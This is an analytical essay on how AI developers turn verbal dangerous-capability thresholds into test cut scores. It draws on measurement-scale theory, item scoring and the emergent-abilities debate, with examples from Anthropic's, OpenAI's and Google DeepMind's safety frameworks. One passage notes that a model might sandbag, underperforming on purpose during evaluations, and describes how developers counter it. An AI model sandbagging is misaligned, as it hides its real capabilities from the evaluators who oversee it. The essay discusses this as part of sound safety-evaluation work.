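# Scale types and item response models for setting dangerous capability thresholds

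## How a safety framework declares a capability threshold crossed

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable ("frontier") AI models sets out which severe harms it guards against, how it tests whether its models can contribute to them, and what safeguards it will add when a model can. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose first version dates from September 2023; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose first version dates from December 2023; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

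All three companies build their frameworks around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, usually described in words, at which the developer must add further safeguards. Tests of AI models produce numbers, so someone at the company has to turn the description into tests and the results into a yes or a no. The answer depends partly on the model and partly on what the company chooses to test, how it scores the results and where it sets the cutoff. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

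### Limits on compute, risk and capability

A developer could in principle avoid defining thresholds in words. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compares the alternatives. A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms let small models do what only large ones could before, and some large models have only benign abilities. The Forum would use compute at most as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

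A risk threshold limits the harm itself, expressed as a combination of probability and size. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they understand how aircraft fail and have long records of flights, but nobody has such records for frontier AI.

Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A model's capabilities are more closely related to harm than the amount of computation is, and a developer can test for them without estimating how many people will try to misuse them. However, a capability threshold doesn't account for the setting in which people will use the model, which also affects the risk.

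### From a feared harm to a verdict

Take the case that most frameworks treat first: a person with a modest scientific education uses a model to make a known biological weapon.

The developer first has to decide how much harm counts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for compliance with Californian and European law, covers risks starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet both documents describe the capability that crosses the threshold in almost identical words, which suggests that the wording is only loosely tied to any particular amount of harm.

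A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done anyway. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for that comparison, but gives no figure for how much assistance counts as "meaningful".

Developers use proxy tests, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, because nobody can run the direct test of giving novices a model and seeing whether they produce a weapon. In an uplift trial, for example, one group works on a harmless but similar laboratory problem with the model's help and another works without it. Question sets cost less. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks template from an organization that evaluates AI models, proposes two for biology,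 both about laboratory protocols: ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice, and BioLP-Bench. Someone must judge how closely such questions match the real task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview lists reasons that measured help may not translate into real risk, including the hands-on knowledge that laboratory workers gain through practice and the difficulty of getting materials.

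The score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Elicitation covers the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the time it gets to reason, and the number of attempts. METR's template quotes a ProtocolQA score of 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview under "consensus@32", in which the model answers 32 times and the most common answer counts. The template's BioLP-Bench figures come from a single attempt. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search tools, rewrote prompts after studying its failures, used a version without the training that makes it refuse, and reported the highest score from several stages of training. The public log of changes to Anthropic's policy includes an admission from October 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though the company judged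 the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026).

Even good elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because users may later find better methods. OpenAI says it treats a one-time result as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper bound.

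Next someone picks a cut score, the number at which a model counts as having reached the stated level. METR prints the tests and some reference scores, and leaves the cut scores blank. Human experts average 79% on ProtocolQA and 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, and the template's advice is to set the limit significantly below both the experts and the reference models. It also asks developers of more advanced models to publish two different numbers for each capability. One is a score below which the developer feels confident that the model lacks the capability. The other is its best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. METR calls the lower number an early warning threshold, and it is an example of an alert threshold: a cut score set low enough that a model reaches it before it reaches the capability threshold. A model that scores between the two numbers has set off the alert, and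 the score alone cannot say whether it is dangerous. (Test designers have formal procedures for filling in such blanks.)

The last step is deciding whether to declare the threshold crossed. OpenAI sets in advance the performance levels that indicate a possible crossing, but it says that passing some tests does not establish a capability, even though failing them helps rule it out. The company then weighs expert opinion, outside evaluations and the soundness of the tests in what it calls a holistic judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments.

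In practice, then, a company can reach more than two verdicts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened its controls on that basis. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the threshold met. During the 25 days in between, OpenAI had not determined whether Astra met the threshold, but treated it as if it did.

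### The wording in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI last revised its framework in April 2025 and judged Astra under that version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working out how to codify its newer practices. The two companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons compare as follows.

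| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and to deploy it | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| What follows | Anthropic maintains or improves its existing protections, including filters on the model's answers | OpenAI puts misuse safeguards in place before release, along with stronger security |
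| Novel weapons | The model can replace a scarce world-class specialist for a well-resourced team | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel one without human intervention |
| What follows | Anthropic extends its protections to more uses and advises policymakers | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

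A model could cross one company's threshold and stay below the other's, even though the rows look alike. Anthropic's lower threshold includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. OpenAI's upper threshold can also be met without novelty, by a model that makes a known, regulated agent unaided. Anthropic compares its models with what people could do using the AI of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, so a given model will look more helpful against OpenAI's baseline. The consequences differ most at the upper threshold, where OpenAI promises a halt. Anthropic recommends stricter measures there for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone.

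Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It traces the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In an April 17, 2026 update to an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) added a category called Tracked Capability Levels. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels start proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. They build a warning into the framework, but each still needs a test and a cut score, as a Critical Capability Level does.

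### Anthropic's retreat from rule-in and rule-out tests

Until 2026, Anthropic had to decide which package of safeguards each model required for each threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold and the matching safeguards were in place. Evaluations helped determine which condition applied. A rule-out test is one that any model with the dangerous capability should pass, so failure shows that the capability is absent. A rule-in test is one that only a model with the capability could pass.

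Rule-out tests are much easier to build, but they stop being useful as models improve. According to METR, a good one uses a task that is a prerequisite for the dangerous capability and that the model cannot do even after the sort of effort a malicious actor with full access would make. Once models can do all the prerequisite tasks, the developer can no longer rule out the capability, but it still has no evidence that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic first had this problem with AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating that work, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company wanted.

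Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy. The company must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the new version puts less weight on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, taking their safeguards into account. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges the drawback that people disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like. Outsiders will find it much harder to hold the company to an overall judgment than to a fixed score on a fixed test.

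In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. It had saturated many of the most objective tests, so the remaining evidence was performance trends, including one on an internal index of general capability, and reports from staff who had used the model. Anthropic calls the trends noisy and backward-looking, and the reports inherently subjective.

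On known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway, and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". This is a sensible way to act under doubt. It also makes the verdict on the threshold matter less, because Anthropic says it may analyze a crossing in less detail when the safeguards are already in place. The approach works as long as the safeguards exist and the company can accept the drawbacks of applying them early.

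Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, and it had evidence for this. In trials that asked for a catastrophic scenario, neither the model alone nor any participant using it produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Specialists who probed the model found it strong at combining published knowledge but weak at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. However, it was the first model to come close to leading experts at designing biological sequences.

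The problem was the threshold's wording, which at the time covered any model able to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such people more productive in general. Anthropic had intended "significantly help" to mean something like constant access to a world-leading expert. The same test results put Mythos Preview over the threshold on the literal reading but not on the intended one.

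Version 3.3, in May, replaced the sentence. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds) whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons. The team it helps might have millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programs. The new wording settles the question about the literal reading. It also lowers the required harm from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. The model must therefore provide more help, but with a wider class of weapons, so it is not obvious whether the new threshold is harder to cross overall.

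### Early and non-arbitrary thresholds

Two standards make it possible to compare ways of setting thresholds.

If an alert comes at time *a* and the dangerous capability arrives at time *c*, the lead time is *c* − *a*. A design is early if its lead time is at least *w*, the time needed to build safeguards. What must fit into the lead time depends on the framework. At its High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model, so it can delay the release until they are ready. At its Critical level, it requires them during development, when the capability may already exist inside the company.

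Astra had little or no lead time by this measure, since the model that set off the alert turned out to have the capability itself. OpenAI compensated by pausing work. It reported that by August 18 it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for safer systems. A pause can substitute for lead time if the developer is willing to accept the disruption. Forecasting would be less disruptive, but it is difficult. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for growth in a model's scale between evaluations, but Anthropic later admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

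A design is non-arbitrary if its verdict stays the same under any change of convention that the data cannot settle, such as the units used to measure a gap. This standard takes the capability threshold as given. It does not cover questions of value, such as how much harm a society should tolerate, which people can argue about openly, or questions of fact, such as whether ProtocolQA scores predict success in a laboratory, which more experiments could answer.

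Two reasonable interpretations of "significantly below human experts" can give opposite results for the same model. In METR's reference scores, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA, against 79% for human experts, and 20% on BioLP-Bench, against 38.4%. Suppose one developer flags a model that comes within 20 percentage points of the experts' score, and another flags a model that reaches 70% of it. On ProtocolQA, only the second developer would flag GPT-4o, which is 21.6 points behind the experts but has 73% of their score. On BioLP-Bench, only the first would, because GPT-4o is 18.4 points behind but has just 52% of their score. Further testing of GPT-4o would not show which rule is right.

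## Scale types and the threshold rules each one permits

The two rules for flagging GPT-4o use the same scores but disagree because one sets a margin of 20 percentage points, which is a difference, and the other sets a threshold at 70% of the experts' score, which is a ratio. The kind of scale the scores are on determines whether either calculation is informative about a model. Physicists and psychologists were debating this long before AI models existed.

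### Stevens's four scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations such as loudness. The committee used a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens as its test case. When it published its final report in 1940, its 19 members still disagreed. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add two sensations. Stevens thought the members were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement".

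In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules give different types of scale. He distinguished these types by their permissible transformations, which are the changes that can be applied to all the numbers at once without losing the information in them.

On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as names, like the numbers on football players' shirts. Any renumbering is permissible as long as different players still have different numbers.

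An ordinal scale adds order. Geologists rank minerals by which ones scratch which, and a harder mineral gets a higher number. Any strictly increasing function is permissible, so hardnesses of 1, 2 and 3 could also be 1, 10 and 1,000. Rescaling keeps the same mineral in the middle of a collection but can change the average hardness to almost any value.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The permissible transformations are *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, because the size of the unit and the zero point are both conventions. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Because this turns 20 °C and 10 °C into 68 °F and 50 °F, which have a different ratio, it is not meaningful to call a 20 °C day twice as warm as a 10 °C day.

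A ratio scale has a non-arbitrary zero, and the only permissible change is multiplication by a constant, *x′* = *ax*. Length, weight and counting are ratio scales, and Stevens put counting foremost among them.

The more information a scale holds, the fewer transformations it permits. Taking logarithms is allowed on an ordinal scale because it preserves the order of values, but not on an interval scale, because it makes equal intervals unequal. In *Absolutely Zero Evidence*, Vieland (2018) takes natural logarithms of Fahrenheit temperatures and calls the result a "rubber scale", since the step from 99 to 100 degrees becomes 0.01 while the step from 49 to 50 becomes 0.02.

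### Statements that survive a change of scale

Stevens listed suitable statistics for each scale type, with medians from the ordinal scale upward and means from the interval scale upward. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, points out a difficulty with this, since converting inches to centimeters changes the value of a mean, yet nobody objects to averaging lengths. The truth of a statement made using the mean has to stay the same after the conversion.

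Hand therefore adopts the definition of "meaningful" that Adams, Fagot and Robinson published in 1965. A statement is meaningful, relative to a scale, if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of that scale. The definition belongs to the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers represent relations between real things, such as one rod being longer than another. A meaningful statement in this sense need not be true or sensible. The claim that a chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane is meaningful because it is false in both feet and meters.

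That example comes from Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, which also gives examples with temperature. Suppose it is 20 °C in Rome and 10 °C in Oslo today, and a month ago it was 12 °C and 7 °C. The gap between the cities has doubled, from 5 degrees to 10. It has also doubled in Fahrenheit, from 9 degrees to 18, so the statement that the gap doubled is meaningful on an interval scale. The paper then compares five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome by the geometric mean, which multiplies values instead of adding them. Paris comes out higher in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17), so the result depends on which temperature scale is used.

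For a safety framework, the statement to test is "this model has crossed the threshold". When the scores are rescaled, any cut score in the rule is converted the same way, as 0 °C becomes 32 °F. If the verdict then changes, it depended on a convention, and the threshold is arbitrary in the sense of the previous section.

### Sorting threshold rules by the scale they require

| Rule for declaring a threshold crossed | Weakest scale that supports it |
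|---|---|
| The score on one test is at least *c* | Ordinal |
| The model reaches the cut score on every test, or on at least two out of three | Ordinal |
| The average over several tests is at least *c* | Interval, with the same unit on every test |
| The model comes within 20 points of human experts | Interval |
| The growth rate of the score has doubled | Interval |
| The model reaches 70% of the experts' score, or is "twice as capable" as an earlier model | Ratio |

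Averages cause the most trouble because they seem harmless. Suppose model A scores 1 and 8 on two tests, model B scores 4 on both, and the developer has set a cut score of 4.25 on the mean. A's mean is 4.5, which crosses the cut score, and B's is 4, which does not. If the scores are only ordinal, their base-2 logarithms are equally valid scores. A's scores then become 0 and 3, with a mean of 1.5, B's become 2 and 2, with a mean of 2, and the cut score becomes 2.09. B now has the higher mean, and neither model crosses the cut score.

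A cut on a single test doesn't have this problem. On the second test alone, A scores above the cut and B scores below it, both before the change (8 and 4, with the cut at 4.25) and after it (3 and 2, with the cut at 2.09).

B's verdict holds on any increasing scale, because both of its scores are below the cut and so their average is too. A's verdict depends on how far its 8 makes up for its 1, and an ordinal scale holds no information about that. The comparison between the models has the same problem. Hand shows that the order of two averages stays the same under every increasing transformation only if one set of scores dominates the other, meaning roughly that it has at least as large a share of high scores wherever one draws the line. Had A scored 4 and 8, its average would have been higher than B's on any increasing scale applied to both tests.

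Equal intervals don't justify averaging scores from tests that have different units. If someone reports the second test in units twice as large, A's scores become 1 and 4 and B's become 4 and 2. B now has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, although a change of unit is permissible on all of Stevens's scales.

A developer who wants to combine tests without assuming any of this can give each test its own cut score and require the model to reach all of them, or some fixed number of them. This rule gives the same result even if each test's scale is stretched separately, but it discards information about how far a model is above or below each cut. Adding an alert threshold to the same test recovers some of that information and also requires only that scores be ordered.

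Predicting the lead time requires more than ordinal scores. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 4, and the dangerous capability corresponds to a score of 8. The yearly gain has doubled from 1 to 2, and two more years at the latest rate would bring a model to 8. On base-2 logarithms, the scores are 0, 1 and 2. The yearly gain is constant, and at that rate next year's model would reach 3, the logarithm of 8. Developers who had only ordinal scores would have no basis for choosing between one year and two.

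Ratio rules are the most demanding because they also depend on where the scale's zero is. Under the 70% rule, a developer would flag GPT-4o because its 57.4% on ProtocolQA is about 73% of the experts' 79%. But ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, so guessing alone scores above zero. If guessing earned 25%, the developer could reasonably treat 25% as the zero. GPT-4o would then have 32.4 points to the experts' 54, or 60%, and the developer would no longer flag it. The gap between them would still be 21.6 points.

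### What percent correct measures

Pass rates are the most common kind of score in safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely solely or mainly on the proportion of tests passed or failed.

A pass rate comes from a count, so on a fixed test it measures items passed on a ratio scale. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has passed twice as many as one that answers 40 correctly. But capability thresholds are about ability, and the count is only a proxy for it.

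Hand discusses a similar case, in which an experimenter measures hunger by the amount of food someone eats. The amount is on a ratio scale, but nobody has a theory connecting it to hunger, so its logarithm would be just as good a measure. Hand therefore concludes that as a measure of hunger the amount is "at best ordinal". By contrast, a spring balance measures weight by the length of a spring, and Newton's and Hooke's laws connect the two.

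If the models that answered 40 and 80 of 100 test questions correctly are given 100 easy questions that both get right, their scores become 70% and 90%. The better model's score falls from twice the other's to about 1.3 times, and its lead falls from 40 percentage points to 20, though neither model has changed. Adding questions that only the better model could answer would have widened the gap instead, so the distance between two models depends on which questions the test includes.

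The order of the models can also depend on the mix of questions. If one model is better at chemistry and another at virology, the number of questions on each subject determines which model scores higher. The scores are at best ordinal because even a ranking requires that the questions all draw on much the same ability.

So both rules for flagging GPT-4o are meaningful as statements about ProtocolQA questions, but they are meaningful as statements about the model's ability in biology only if there is a way to relate the questions to that ability. Item response models are an attempt to do this, though researchers disagree about whether the models' scales have equal intervals.

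### The objection from football numbers

Many statisticians think Stevens's restrictions do more harm than good. Frederic Lord worked at the Educational Testing Service, where people routinely averaged test scores. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952), he tried to rebut what he called a "libel" on test scores and on the statistical work done with them. He made the case again as a parable in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), which people still cite.

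A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that they are too low. The professor consults a statistician, who averages the numbers. The professor objects that they are only names, but the statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from. The numbers originally in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, and the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. For a random sample of 1,600, the standard error is 16/√1,600, or 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is 10 standard errors too low. Whatever the distribution, the chance of a gap that large is below 1 in 100. Averaging nominal numbers, which Stevens would forbid, has therefore led to the sensible conclusion that someone evidently tampered with the machine.

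Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, answered that the freshmen had already stopped using the numbers as names when they complained that theirs were low. If the shirts had carried arbitrary symbols, the freshmen could not have made that complaint, and no one could have averaged the symbols.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, go further and argue that the parable follows Stevens's rules. The statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the identity of the players. He does not really test whether anyone tampered with the machine, since the sophomores could have removed all the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99 and left the average unchanged, and his test would have missed it. He measures how far the machine is biased toward low or high numbers, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom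 argue that this bias is on an interval scale.

This seems right. A developer can use the mean score over a fixed set of questions as good evidence that one model passes more of them than another, and that the difference isn't due to luck. Treating the mean as an amount of ability is doubtful.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object more broadly that data have no inherent scale type, because the type depends on the question being asked. They describe a raffle at a reception where tickets were numbered from 1 in order of arrival. When number 126 won, one guest checked whether it was hers, which treats the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who had number 56, concluded that he had come too early to win, which uses the order.

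They also note, following the statistician John Tukey, that hardly any real instrument meets Stevens's definitions exactly. A slightly miscalibrated instrument does not have perfectly equal intervals, but reducing its readings to ranks would discard most of their information. Stevens granted that averaging ordinal scores often "leads to fruitful results", and that the error depends on how unequal the intervals are.

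Hand replies that looking for patterns is different from testing a claim. An analyst may transform and average data freely while exploring it, but testing a definite claim requires knowing that the answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Declaring a threshold crossed is clearly a case of testing. Velleman and Wilkinson come close to this view when they recommend that analysts who have reached a conclusion check whether the data could plausibly support the scale it requires. A developer can apply the same check to a threshold rule.

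Hand also describes a way to check whether a conclusion holds when the scores are somewhere between ordinal and interval. For a clinical trial with the categories none, mild, moderate and severe, he suggests fixing none and severe at 0 and 1, then trying every possible pair of values for mild and moderate that keeps the categories in order, to see whether the conclusion ever changes. Model A would fail a much less demanding check. If we take the square root of the scores, its mean no longer crosses the threshold, because the mean becomes 1.91 and the cut score becomes 2.06.

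Another option is to let the procedure define the quantity, which Hand calls operational measurement. A company could announce that "dangerous" means a mean of at least 4.25 on these two tests in these units, and there would then be no hidden ability for the number to misrepresent. Hand quotes a critic, Niederée, who thought this would suit "bureaucrats, say, who just want to establish plausible formal decision rules". Safety frameworks need formal decision rules, so the idea deserves more respect here than Niederée gave it. Hand defends it where everyone uses the same conventions or where the numbers make good predictions. But the frameworks describe their thresholds as the ability to help someone make a weapon. A company that replaced this description with the number would have a clear rule, but it would still have to explain why a mean of 4.25 matters.

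### Averaging the scores of search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have already had this dispute about their own tests. They run an engine on many queries, score each page of results and average the scores. One common score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result.

Suppose each query has one relevant result. Engine A ranks it first for one query and fifth for another, and engine B ranks it second both times. A's reciprocal ranks are 1 and 0.2, so it has the better mean reciprocal rank, 0.6 compared with B's 0.5. But B is better by average position, which is 2 for B and 3 for A.

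According to *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (Giner, 2023), the argument began when Norbert Fuhr advised colleagues to avoid averages of this kind and Tetsuya Sakai defended them. Fuhr, Ferrante and Ferro then proposed a repair they call intervalization. The researcher lists every possible page of results, sorts the pages by their original scores and uses each page's place in the list as its new score, which makes the steps between consecutive scores equal. In the example above, this amounts to counting positions, so B would win.

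Alistair Moffat objected, and Ferrante and colleagues quote him at length in their response. He argues that any of the usual measures is an interval scale if its values correspond to how useful some definite group of users finds each page. Spacing the values evenly would then distort a good measurement, and it is unlikely to help if the values don't correspond. Ferrante and colleagues answer that equal spacing is one of the axioms used to prove that an interval scale exists, and that having a good reason for one's numbers doesn't make statements about them invariant.

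Moffat has the stronger argument about spacing, because a thermometer that could show only 0, 10 and 30 degrees would still measure on an interval scale. Intervalization keeps only the order of the original scores and replaces them with equally spaced numbers, but it can't make the steps equally important to a user. However, Moffat's condition is a factual claim about users that someone has to check for each measure, and until then the average rests on an assumption.

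Giner thinks the two sides hold different theories of measurement, and that Moffat's is close to the operational one. Under Giner's own classification, which is representational, a measure is an interval scale if its possible values are evenly spaced. Accuracy and recall (the share of relevant documents that the engine finds) qualify. Reciprocal rank and average precision (which also rewards putting relevant results near the top) are only ordinal, so researchers shouldn't average them over queries. Giner remarks that the newer measures were designed to capture more of what users value and lost their formal properties as a result. Evenly spaced values prove little about usefulness. Accuracy rises in equal steps because each document counts once, and percent correct does because each item counts once.

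Hand had encountered the same puzzle with speed and duration. One group of travelers can take longer on average than another and yet have a higher average speed. He says speed and duration are different quantities, each with a valid mean. Comparing means becomes a problem when both are used as stand-ins for a third quantity, because the data then determine only that quantity's order. Position and reciprocal rank are stand-ins for usefulness, and test scores are stand-ins for dangerous ability. An AI developer who averages several tests therefore needs the same kind of evidence as Moffat, some reason to think that a point on one test represents as much danger as a point on another.

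### Proposals for AI tests

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers state the scale type of whatever they measure, partly because the methods engineers use to calculate risk require variables with known scale types. Perrier sorts some familiar quantities by Stevens's scheme. A model's type of architecture is nominal, and its rank on a leaderboard is ordinal. Training time, energy use and number of parameters are measured on ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from an item response model. Perrier also warns that a single scale of capability may not exist, since one model can outperform another on some tasks and do worse on others. The ratio-scale quantities in this list are all resources, which are the easiest to measure but the least informative about danger.

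Yu and colleagues apply similar ideas to safety benchmarks. They note that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm. Only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. They recommend that authors explain whether the steps on a severity scale are equal, grow rapidly, or mark a catastrophic limit.

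The numbers assigned to a scale's levels can decide which model looks worse. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues start from a clinical scale with levels 0 to 3 and use experts' judgments to convert them to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one model fails badly in two scenarios at level 2 and another fails just as badly in one scenario at level 3. The first model looks worse if the raw levels are added, by 4 to 3, but the second looks worse with the converted values, by 1 to 0.8. The converted values are still judgments, but they are stated explicitly, so other experts can dispute them.

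Yu and colleagues also suggest tying scores to countable events. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and a similar share, 95.1%, of hateful or toxic ones. After accounting for how often people make such requests, the estimates are about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hateful or toxic content. These estimates are event frequencies on a ratio scale, so halving one means half as many harmful answers, provided that real requests resemble the test prompts.

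## All-or-nothing scores, graded scores and sudden jumps

Testers have to decide what counts as a pass before they can count how many items a model passes. If an item is a laboratory procedure with 20 steps, an all-or-nothing metric gives credit only for getting every step right, while a graded metric gives credit for partial progress, such as the share of steps completed. A model can score near zero on the all-or-nothing metric when its graded score is already high.

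People who say that an AI ability appeared suddenly may mean that the metric is discontinuous, so an almost correct answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1. They may mean that the model changed discontinuously and has a skill that slightly smaller models lacked entirely. Or they may mean that the model's usefulness rose sharply because it now completes tasks it used to fail.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak (2023) gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a 1-meter hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost 0 to almost 1 within a short period. This sudden change matters if there is something valuable on the other side of the hurdle, because the athlete can now reach it.

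### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model passes each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the result. The probability of complete success is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For 20 steps:

| Chance of passing each step | Average number of steps passed | Chance of passing all 20 | Chance of no complete success in ten trials |
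|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.36 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.82 | Below 0.1% |

If the developer's cut score is 50% complete success, a model reaches it when *p*^20 = 0.5, so *p* = 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.966. A model that has improved from 0.80 to 0.96 per step has a complete success rate of 44%, which is still below the cut, but it needs less than one more percentage point per step to reach it. Raising per-step success from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.3 percentage points to the rate of complete success, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15.

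The curve is steep but continuous. Only the verdict changes abruptly, from "not crossed" to "crossed" at 0.966.

Small tests make the rise look more abrupt than it is. A tester who runs ten trials at *p* = 0.80 has an 89% chance of seeing no successes and may report that the model cannot do the task. The tester would need about 260 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Scoring every step separately gives 200 results from the same ten trials, enough to estimate *p* with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

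Because *p*^20 is a strictly increasing function of *p*, both metrics rank models in the same order. A threshold of 50% complete success is equivalent to a threshold of 96.6% of steps. The metrics differ only in the size of the gains between models, which an ordinal scale doesn't record. Calling a rise "sharp" is therefore a claim about intervals, and it can be true on one metric and false on the other.

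Two patterns remain after any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of the score. One is a true gap, where the score skips a range of values however finely one varies model size. The other is a stretch where the score makes no progress. Both are better evidence than a steep rise that something changed in the model itself.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this definition, the trend in smaller models' scores alone can't predict such an ability. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations (13 billion parameters). The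 scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, may hide small improvements that compound. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even at sizes where the usual scores had not changed. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

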